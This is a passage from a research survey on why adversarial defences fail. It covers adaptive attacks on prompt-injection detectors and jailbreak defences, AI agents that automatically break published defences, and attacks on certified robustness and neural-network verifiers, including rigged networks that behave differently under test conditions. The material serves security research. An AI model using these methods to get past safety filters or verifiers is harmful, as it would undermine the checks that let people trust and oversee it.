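- Of four separate detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.
- MELON relies on a test prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

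Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. In the subset of cases where they compared automated search with the participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant found a working attack in every case.

### Why designers miss the failure

Designers usually test their own defences, and even honest designers can be too lenient. Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack must come after the defence is complete, and they compare a final one to evaluating a model on test data. A team that adjusts its defence until its own attack fails has, in effect, trained on the test data. Tramèr and colleagues state the danger as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Designers also have little reason to keep trying after their attack fails, since their paper is then complete and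 a successful attack would usually ruin it.

These repeated failures can be explained without assuming bad faith. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, but by 2020 every team in the later study had either published its code or supplied it on request.

Outsiders don't have much reason to check either. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, observe that academics typically do not count breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Researchers therefore tend to wait until they can break eight, ten or thirteen at once before publishing an attack. Re-testing is also tedious. The team found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence for image classifiers and narrowed them to 211 varied ones with public code. They could get only 46 of those to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. They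 count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective, so outsiders have probably never seriously tried to break most of the others.

Complicated designs are harder still to check, and they can look robust only because they are awkward to attack. One of the thirteen defences from 2020 combined three networks, four scores, a lot of randomness and a separate detection step. Training one version of ME-Net would have taken about ten years of processor time, so Tramèr and colleagues did not test that version. Complexity also misleads the designers. One team tried to beat its own detector by optimising four goals at once, which seldom works well. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for a confident wrong answer first, then moved the image back towards the original until the detector accepted it. This attack reduced accuracy to zero.

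Researchers also still want a better defence. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training withstands adaptive tests but still has its old drawbacks. Getting the same protection with fewer drawbacks would be a real advance, which presumably helps explain why researchers keep claiming to have done it.

Defences for language models keep failing in large part because they are tested on static benchmarks. Many designers also train on the same kind of prompts that they test with. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 conference paper, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested an AI attacker in 21 scenarios. It succeeded 0–1% of the time when only its first message counted. When it could watch the responses and try again for 15 rounds, it succeeded 8.3–19.0% of the time, depending on the model under attack. Some of that increase could come from repetition alone,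 because 15 independent tries at 1% each would succeed 14% of the time. But real attackers can also try repeatedly, and a test that counts only one message misses the effects of both repetition and adaptation.

Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models. With images, the attacker has to stay inside the perturbation ball and change the label, and a program can check both. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that "harmful" output has no such definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it. Some of these judges count anything short of a refusal as a successful attack, and some attacks fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that used the same judge as its own filter would get a perfect score by definition. Developers also update closed models without announcing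 it, so researchers can't be sure they are repeating an earlier test on the same system.

The vagueness of "harmful" can't be the whole explanation. As Zhan and colleagues note, whether an agent has carried out an injected command can be checked directly, yet defences against prompt injection failed just as badly as those against jailbreaks. Vagueness makes jailbreak results harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why the designers of injection defences tested them with a fixed list of attacks.

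### Did the guidelines help?

Carlini and Wagner had ended their 2017 paper by advising designers to use the strongest known attacks, show that an informed attacker fails, report how often a detector rejects harmless images, test on more than handwritten digits, and release their code. They conceded that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they had examined followed none of it.

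In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned such advice into guidelines for designers, readers and reviewers, which they kept open to revision. The group included Papernot, who had helped invent defensive distillation, and the people who had broken it and other defences. They wrote that most papers proposing a defence are quickly shown to be incorrect, and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security.

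Adaptive testing had become more common in image classification by 2020, but a team can carry out a recommended check and still misread the result. The designers of the defence based on error-correcting codes ran one common check, which was to plot accuracy as the permitted change grew. Accuracy dropped steeply, and they took this as crucial evidence against gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% when the permitted change was 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture into the same flat grey. No classifier can sort identical grey squares into ten equally common classes with more than 10% accuracy, so the attack had to be failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the fault to a chain of logarithms and exponentials that should have cancelled out but made the gradient unstable in computer arithmetic.

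Evaluators still need judgement when they use standard software, because a badly implemented attack makes every defence look better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which benchmarks attacks, warns against relying on ready-made implementations without validating them.

Much of the progress did not carry over to language models. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language-model defences worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because designers who do use an optimised attack generally reuse one from earlier work unchanged. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agent security still use a fixed attack strategy.

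### Cheaper testing

AI agents could make re-testing much cheaper. AutoAdvExBench, the source of the figures on unrunnable code, tests whether they can break defences for image classifiers unaided. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level. In early 2025 the best agent on real research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 implementations, or 21%. On 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18, or 75%. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even at the highest price an agent could attack all 75 for about $280.

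The agents' failures had more to do with software than with the robustness of the defences. The best agent could not get 20 of the 51 real implementations into a form it could attack, and it found no way to compute a gradient for another nine. It broke half of the remaining 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have. Better coding agents should overcome such obstacles, and the models in this test are now long out of date. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken, since they may have set some defences up badly.

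*Claudini* (2026) used newer agents to develop attacks on language models, starting from more than thirty published methods. The agents' best attack succeeded 100% of the time against the largest version of MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. Against a model that OpenAI released to screen dangerous requests, the success rate reached 80%, while existing methods stayed below 50%. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence.

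Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and they had good evidence about the tools of the time. AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely by hand. An agent that can read a defence's code and rewrite its own attack is much closer to a human researcher than AutoAttack is, but the human contestants' lead over automated search suggests that it is still not a full substitute.

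Cheap testing should expose false claims sooner. Testing a defence no longer has to wait until a few specialists have broken enough defences for a paper, and designers can't use cost as an excuse when a re-test costs a few dollars. However, designers may adjust their defences until a particular attack agent fails, which would turn that agent into one more static test. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target.

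### Can a partial defence still be useful?

Defenders can reply that these tests set too high a standard. Few real attackers have a copy of the model, a description of the defence and unlimited computing power, and a defence that makes attacks harder may be worth having even if an expert can beat it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines whether defences that a fully informed attacker has broken might still work against a weaker one. Rando and colleagues also acknowledge the view that several imperfect layers could be secure enough in practice.

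There is some evidence that imperfect defences are still useful. The detector based on random switching forced attackers to make changes five times larger on CIFAR-10. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unsophisticated attacks. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, resisted attack in about nine cases out of ten, even over 15 rounds.

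Secrecy seems to add less protection than defenders might hope. Carlini and Wagner attacked the random-switching detector without access to its parameters, by first developing the attack on a similar network they trained themselves. On handwritten digits they succeeded 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with slightly larger changes to the images. Keeping MELON's prompt hidden likewise made a difference of only 19 percentage points.

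The reply also replaces the original claim, that attacks will fail, with the weaker claim that they will be harder to carry out. A near-zero attack success rate on a static test supports neither claim. To support the weaker one, a defence's designers would have to measure how much time, money or skill an adaptive attacker needs with and without the defence. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence that can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors does not have the kind of security that cryptography gets from hard computations.

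Designers would also have to report how much their defences disrupt legitimate use. The 2026 survey of agent security found that most published evaluations leave out false alarms. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. If an agent with that defence handled 1,000 messages, ten of them malicious, it would stop nine or ten attacks and block 396 harmless messages.

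The value of a partial defence depends on how easily an attacker can try again. If a defence stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes twenty attempts has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. That may be acceptable where each attempt takes substantial resources or risks exposure, but an attacker who plants instructions in emails can send twenty with almost no effort.

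## What does a robustness certificate leave unprotected?

Because attackers kept breaking defences that had only passed tests, some researchers turned to classifiers whose robustness they could prove. Such a classifier's answer can come with a certificate, a computed guarantee that no attack within a stated distance of the input, called the certified radius, can change the answer.

The mathematics behind these certificates is sound, although rounding errors can make a certificate false on a real computer, which is a failure of the implementation premise. The specification premise fails because people want an answer that is correct and that nobody has tampered with, while the theorem guarantees only that the answer stays the same for inputs within a fixed distance of the original.

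### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one that provides robustness certificates. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so it tends to mask them.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the winning label stays the same for every change smaller than

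R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where R is the certified radius, measured as straight-line distance. The noise added to each number in the image follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label is p_A, and the probability for the runner-up is p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that a share p of the curve lies to the left of Φ⁻¹(p). For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

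When there are only two labels, A and B, the proof finds the easiest classifier to attack among all those that give label A to 99% of the noisy copies around the image. If the attacker moves the image in a given direction, the easiest classifier is one with a flat boundary at right angles to that direction and the other 1% of copies beyond it. That boundary is 2.326 × 0.5, or 1.163, from the image. If the attacker moves the image by 1, the boundary is only 0.163 away, but 63% of the noisy copies still get label A. The vote is tied only when the image reaches the boundary. Any other classifier that starts with 99% keeps at least as many votes for A, so no change smaller than 1.163 can flip the result.

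The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which can be a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

In practice, a program has to estimate p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, and then took p_B to be at most 1 − p_A. If the lower limit is not above one half, the program abstains. Because p_A is estimated from random samples, there is a chance of up to 0.1% that a certificate is false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales up a type of certificate that uses no random sampling, argues that even this chance is too high for security-critical uses. Removing the randomness would not fix problems with the specification, though.

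Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at full resolution.

These distances are small, however. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, each of the image's 150,528 values moves by 0.003, less than one brightness step out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 image, each value moves by 0.021. A certificate of 1.16 therefore does not cover the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation ball, in which every value can move by up to 0.031.

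Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can also stop the classifier from answering. In the worked example, a change of 1.15 could leave label A with only 51% of the votes. A program that checks a few hundred copies could not establish such a narrow lead with confidence, so it would abstain.

### Why a certified answer can be wrong

The formula for R uses the probability of the classifier's most probable label, whether or not that label is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, it would certify every image to a radius of 0.34. With ten equally common classes, 90% of its certified answers would be wrong.

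Certified accuracy accounts for correctness only because researchers know the true labels of their test images. A deployed classifier receives an unlabelled image that someone may already have altered, and the certificate applies to that image, not the original. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 shows that if someone altered the image by less than 0.5, the alteration did not change the classifier's label. But a larger change can move the image deep into a region where the classifier gives the wrong label, and the classifier will certify that label too.

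### The Shadow Attack

Ordinary attacks tend to stop just across the boundary between two labels, where the certified radius is close to zero, so an operator might hope to catch them by rejecting images with a small radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack to defeat this check by producing a wrong label with a large certified radius.

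The attack penalises changes that shift the average colour, vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, or affect red, green and blue differently, but it sets no fixed limit on distance from the original image. This favours smooth lightening and darkening, which can add up to a large distance without looking odd. Subject to these penalties, the attack searches for a change that gives hundreds of noisy copies of the image the same wrong label, because a large certified radius requires the copies' labels to match.

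The attack on randomised smoothing found an adversarial example for every image it tried, excluding those on which the classifier had abstained. A stricter version, which changed all three colour channels by the same amount, succeeded 98.5% of the time. The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
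| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had stronger certificates than the right ones, so rejecting weakly certified images would mostly remove genuine ones. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their attack produced larger radii on average across settings, but their figures show smaller ones at the two higher noise levels on ImageNet. To save computing time, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels for each ImageNet image, so a more thorough attack might do better. Even against the attack they ran, the radius would be a poor detector. If the radii at σ = 0.5 roughly follow bell curves with the reported spreads, rejecting images with radii below 0.5 would remove about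 30% of genuine ImageNet images and still accept about a quarter of the attacked ones.

The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, which uses no random noise. CROWN-IBP computes the range of values that each number inside the network could take as the input varies within the perturbation ball, and issues a certificate if no combination of values in those ranges could change the label. Ghiasi and colleagues attacked eight of the larger CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255. On average, these networks gave a correct and certified label to 29% of unaltered images, and a wrong but certified label to 33% of attacked images.

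### Ghost certificates

Shadow Attack images differ from the originals by large distances, so people might notice the more heavily altered ones. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, tried to produce misleading certificates with much smaller changes. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026.

Their attack divides a picture into regions with natural boundaries, such as the outline of an animal, and finds the regions that most influence the classifier. It then changes only the top five, keeping the altered image within a set straight-line distance of the original, between 2 and 10. In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed the image by 13.28 and got a wrong label with a certified radius of 1.14, while the new attack changed it by only 4 and got a radius of 1.23.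 That is the largest radius these tests can certify with 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, so presumably every copy got the same wrong label.

Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified ImageNet images for each combination of defence and noise level. Their results were clearest for targeted attacks, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and succeeds only if the classifier certifies that label. Against three networks voting together at a noise level of σ = 0.25, their attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with just over 20% for the Shadow Attack. It succeeded less often at higher noise levels.

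When any wrong label counted as a success, the success rate against the same three networks was close to 100%, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack. These rates may be too high, because the paper's appendix defines success to include every image that no longer gets a certificate for its original label. That appears to include images on which the classifier abstained.

DensePure, one of the strongest certified defences, uses an image generator to remove the noise from each copy before a large classifier labels it. At σ = 0.25, the new attack succeeded 30% to 100% of the time, depending on how much it could change the image, compared with 30–65% for the Shadow Attack. Vo and colleagues still found DensePure the most effective of the three defences they tested.

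They describe their changes as imperceptible, which is plausible for the smaller ones. A change of 4, spread evenly over a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, moves each number there by about 5 out of 255. But their user study only compared the new attack's images with the Shadow Attack's. Participants chose the new ones as more natural 74% of the time at the smallest distance and around 60% at the largest three. This shows that the changes are less noticeable than the Shadow Attack's, but not that people would fail to notice them beside the original.

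### Changing the picture but not the answer

Certificates also don't prevent errors in which the model's answer should change but doesn't. If an attacker alters a 3 so that people see a 5, and the change stays inside the certified radius, the classifier must still answer "3". Such an image is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with that limit can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which makes an original stroke hard to tell from one the attacker added.

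The researchers used a program to alter 100 images of digits. For each image, it found the nearest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit ε allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images mixed with unaltered ones. All 40 agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so they were reliable judges. At ε = 0.4, most of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

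| Measurement on the certified classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Certified accuracy on the test set at ε = 0.4 | 87% |
| Agreement with the original labels on automatic examples | 96% |
| Agreement with people's labels on automatic examples | 63% |
| Agreement with people's labels on handmade examples | 12% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63% for the automatic examples. The classifier kept its answers, as the proof guaranteed, so it was wrong about the digits that had changed. On the handmade examples, it did about as well as random guessing.

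A larger certified radius is therefore not always better. In the same study, an undefended network's labels matched people's new labels on 51% of the automatically generated examples that had changed people's minds, while those of a robust model called Binary-ABS matched on only 8%. A designer also can't avoid the problem just by choosing the right radius. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise. Both are the same straight-line distance from the original, so no fixed distance separates the pineapple, which a classifier should react to, from the noise, which it should ignore.

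A better distance measure could, in principle, place any two images that people label the same way closer together than any two they label differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying images perfectly, because a program could use it to label any image by copying its nearest neighbour's label.

Digits at ε = 0.4 are an extreme case, which the researchers chose because no other image task had models with strong robustness. CIFAR-10 is a milder case. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 10% of attacked images also fool people. Training may offer a partial remedy. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of adversarial example when a network trains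 on both at once, although this robustness was tested, not certified.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) changes the shape of the certified region by adding more noise in the directions in which similar images differ. In a smile-detection test on 100 photographs of faces, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The two figures are hard to compare because the same σ stands for different amounts of noise in the two methods. The new region also includes only changes that combine a limited set of directions, at most 500 in these tests. An attacker who changes a single pixel will usually move the image outside this region, so the method certifies robustness to natural variation but gives up protection against deliberate attacks.

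### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certificate can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICML 2024) describes an attack that uses this information. The attack first uses the certified radius to skip the area around the original image where no attack can succeed. Once it finds an image that the model mislabels, it checks the certificate there. If the wrong label has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move the image almost 0.3 back towards the original and be sure that the label stays wrong. Repeating this makes the change to the original smaller and harder to notice.

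On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this attack found the smallest change of any method for 87% of the images attacked. Its median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for projected gradient descent, and it took about a quarter of the time. The gap between the medians was much wider on ImageNet (1.14 against 2.05), but this attack succeeded on only 63% of images there, compared with 82% for projected gradient descent. The ImageNet medians therefore cover different images, and this attack may have failed on the harder ones.

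Cullen and colleagues advise operators to release only the predicted label. Hiding only the radius would not be enough, because anyone who has the label probabilities and σ can calculate it. Their advice makes sense against outsiders, but an attacker with a copy of the model can run the certification program themselves.

### What do users take "certified" to mean?

Defenders of certificates can reply that none of these attacks contradicts what anyone proved, and the attackers agree. Ghiasi and colleagues call the certificate's statement "still technically correct", Vo and colleagues say they do not invalidate any certificates, and Tramèr and colleagues accept the proof behind the 87% figure.

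In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that people will take "certified" as a promise of security and may neglect other precautions. They consider the objections that partial protection is better than none, and that certificates are still a research tool for experts who know their limits. They answer that non-experts will increasingly rely on such systems, and that false confidence could reduce security by more than the certificate increases it. They also call for research into what users expect, so their concern is a prediction rather than a measured result.

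There is some evidence that the word "certificate" misleads even specialists. Ghiasi and colleagues, whose paper is about the limits of certificates, introduce them as "a rigorous guarantee that the input is not adversarially manipulated". This definition omits the distance limit, which their own attack exploits.

The reply successfully defends the theorem, and certified accuracy is still useful to developers for comparing classifiers. But the reply does not justify using a certificate to decide whether to trust a particular answer. An operator making that decision would also need evidence that the classifier is accurate on the kind of images it will receive, that attackers cannot make changes larger than the certified radius, and that changes within the radius do not alter what the picture shows.

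## Can a certified network fail inside its certified range?

A certified network can fail inside its certified range because the proofs behind certificates assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Rounding can make a certificate false, so that an input inside the certified radius gets a different label. This differs from the Shadow Attack and similar attacks, which left every certificate true and exploited what it did not cover.

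### How computers round

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, as a limited string of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can represent only even integers, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Working from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Reordering the sum as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1, even in single precision, because the large numbers cancel first.

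A neural network adds up thousands of products for each answer, in an order that depends on the processor, the software and the number of inputs it handles at once. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, and neither output may match that of the exact network in the proof.

Three different faults can make a certificate false:

- Rounding in the network: the proof is right about the exact network, but the running network computes something else.
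- Rounding in the verifier: the verifier's own arithmetic goes wrong, and it reports a property that even the exact network lacks.
- Programming errors in the verifier: the code does not carry out the method that somebody proved sound.

Doing the verifier's calculations in exact arithmetic cures only rounding in the verifier.

### Rounding in the verifier

For every input, a complete verifier is supposed to prove either that a network is robust around that input or that it is not. One such verifier, MIPVerify, translates the question into equations and inequalities and uses a general-purpose solver on them. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a network for which MIPVerify gives the wrong answer.

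The network contains a neuron that adds a huge number ω, its negative −ω, and 1. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1, the correct sum. The verifier's solver can add the numbers in a different order, and if ω is above 2⁵³, it can lose the 1 and get 0. The neuron then works as a switch in the running network, but the verifier treats it as always off.

Zombori and colleagues wired this switch into a classifier of handwritten digits trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. If the top left pixel, which is black in every test image, is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. An attacker can therefore get a wrong answer from any image, so the true error rate under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

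An attacker can disguise a suspiciously large weight of 10¹⁷ as a product of smaller weights, averaging only about 2, spread over 50 extra layers. The verifier still missed almost all the switches disguised this way. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion, which leaves accuracy unaffected but stops ω and −ω from cancelling. This permanently disables the switch about half the time. In a network where the switch survived, the verifier found the problem for 98.3% of test images. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

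Rounding can also produce false certificates for models that nobody has tampered with, as Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed. For a linear classifier with weights w and bias b, the distance from an input x to the decision boundary is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. If rounding makes the computed R slightly too large, there is a thin shell of inputs inside the certified radius but across the boundary. The attack moves x straight towards the boundary, as far as the computed R allows, and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

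Computing the length of a change also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues counted successes in two ways. The lenient count uses the length that ordinary software computes, and the strict count requires the true length to be within the radius. For neural networks, they first found an adversarial image, then ran a verifier to check whether the network was robust up to that image's distance from the original. A sound verifier would never certify the network at that distance, because the adversarial image is a counterexample.

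| Model | Source of the certificate | Success, lenient count | Success, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Formula for R | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of digits | Formula for R | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network restricted to positive hidden weights | Solver | 60.76% | not tested |
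| Network trained normally | Solver | 15.83% | not tested |

The violations can be tiny, even though these rates sound alarming. In one of their examples, the rounding error in the radius is in the thirteenth decimal place. An attacker gains almost nothing from an error this small, because an image just outside the true radius would look the same and get the same wrong label.

Jin and colleagues argue that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not enough, whatever the margin's size. They constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000, although the relative error was tiny because the radius was above 10¹⁶. They propose interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up at every step, and reports the lower limit for the radius. With this change, their attack on random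 linear classifiers never succeeded.

They also reported attack success rates of up to 21.11% against randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022) could not reproduce this result in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. They point out that the attack compared simple majority votes and tried many candidates, so some of its successes may have been due to chance in the sampling.

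In their own counterexample, the certified radius is wrong by much more than a rounding error. The classifier takes a single number x and checks whether (x − a) + a equals x, where a is 210/255, or about 0.82. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal. In floating-point arithmetic they were equal for all the noisy copies of 0.82 but for only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. With 100,000 copies and a noise level of σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certified that the answer at 0.82 would not change within a radius of 1.26. But the majority vote is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

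The theorem fails here because it assumes that when two images are close, most noisy copies of one could also have come from the other, so their votes must be similar. But adding noise to a floating-point number can reach only some of the representable values nearby, and a different starting number reaches different ones. The effect is slight for one number but compounds over an image. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image has a neighbour, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, for which a noisy copy of the original image has at most a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the neighbour.

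They used this to build a classifier that sorts 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two groups with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, although a change of length 1 or less is enough to flip every answer. A company could add such a component to an ordinary classifier and have it take over only for inputs near a leaked test set. They compare this to what carmakers did with diesel engines that detected laboratory tests.

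To fix the problem, Voráček and Hein draw the noisy brightness levels directly as whole numbers, using probabilities computed to very high precision. This increased the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. The certified accuracy of ordinary classifiers barely changed, which suggests that rounding had not noticeably inflated their earlier results.

### Programming errors in the verifier

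Programming errors in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to difficult cases. If one verifier reports that a network is robust, and no other tool can prove or refute this, the result may reflect a real advance or a bug. At a 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported success on every case in a set of vision transformers (a type of image network), but the result later turned out to be unsound.

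Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers on networks with known errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. Strong gradient attacks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found none of the 206. Any verifier that reports robustness around one of these inputs must be wrong.

Three well-known verifiers certified false properties. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in at least one setting each, reported all nine false properties of one network as true. Both used a software library that handled averaging layers correctly only when the windows sat side by side, with no gaps or overlaps. Otherwise, it gave wrong results without a warning. Comparing the two verifiers would not have exposed the mistake, since they shared it. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou accepted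 19 of the 20 false properties of vision transformers, for reasons that remain unknown. Zhou and colleagues found no false claims from a fourth verifier, PyRAT, or from Marabou's 2024 version, which did not support vision transformers.

*SoundnessBench* has since become part of the annual verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every property is false, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 cases and had one incorrect result. NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. These figures overstate the number of false proofs because they include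 cases where a tool reported that a property was false without supplying a valid counterexample.

Rounding also makes it hard to score entries in verification competitions. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof.

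### Rounding in the network

Even a flawless verifier can prove properties of a network that differs from the one deployed. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its results hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed network can produce on its actual hardware and software. They argue that existing verifiers are designed only for theoretical soundness.

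In one test, researchers hid switches in a digit classifier that respond to the computer running it rather than to the image. One switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which reveals whether the network is running in single or double precision. The classifier was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% accurate in the other.

Other switches respond to the order in which numbers are added. With one of them, the classifier scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor and software. Testing it only in batches would have missed the failure.

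Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers. All ten missed the precision switch and caught the easiest order switch, and four caught a harder one. All ten missed the hardest order switch, which adds 512 ones, then a huge number, then its negative. That switch never triggered in any of the eight environments they tried, so counting the miss as a failure assumes that a verifier should cover every possible order of addition. They defend this assumption by arguing that it is very hard to know which orders a complex system will use.

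They do not offer a practically sound verifier. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is computationally intractable, and they expect any solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment.

### Ordinary networks and rigged ones

An attacker designed these networks, so they show what rounding can do but not how much it matters for a network built without malicious intent. Murray (2026) measured both in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

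Murray studied a certifier that computes the margin between the winning label's score and each other label's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much each margin can change per unit of distance, so if every margin exceeds L × ε, no input within ε of the original can get a different label. The certifier calculates in exact fractions and its developers had formally verified it, so rounding in the network was almost the only possible fault left. The certifier also overestimates L to be safe, which might have been enough to absorb the rounding.

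False certificates still occurred. Murray found 30 counterexamples for each of three single-precision networks, but at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. At half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, counterexamples appeared at radii up to about 0.009.

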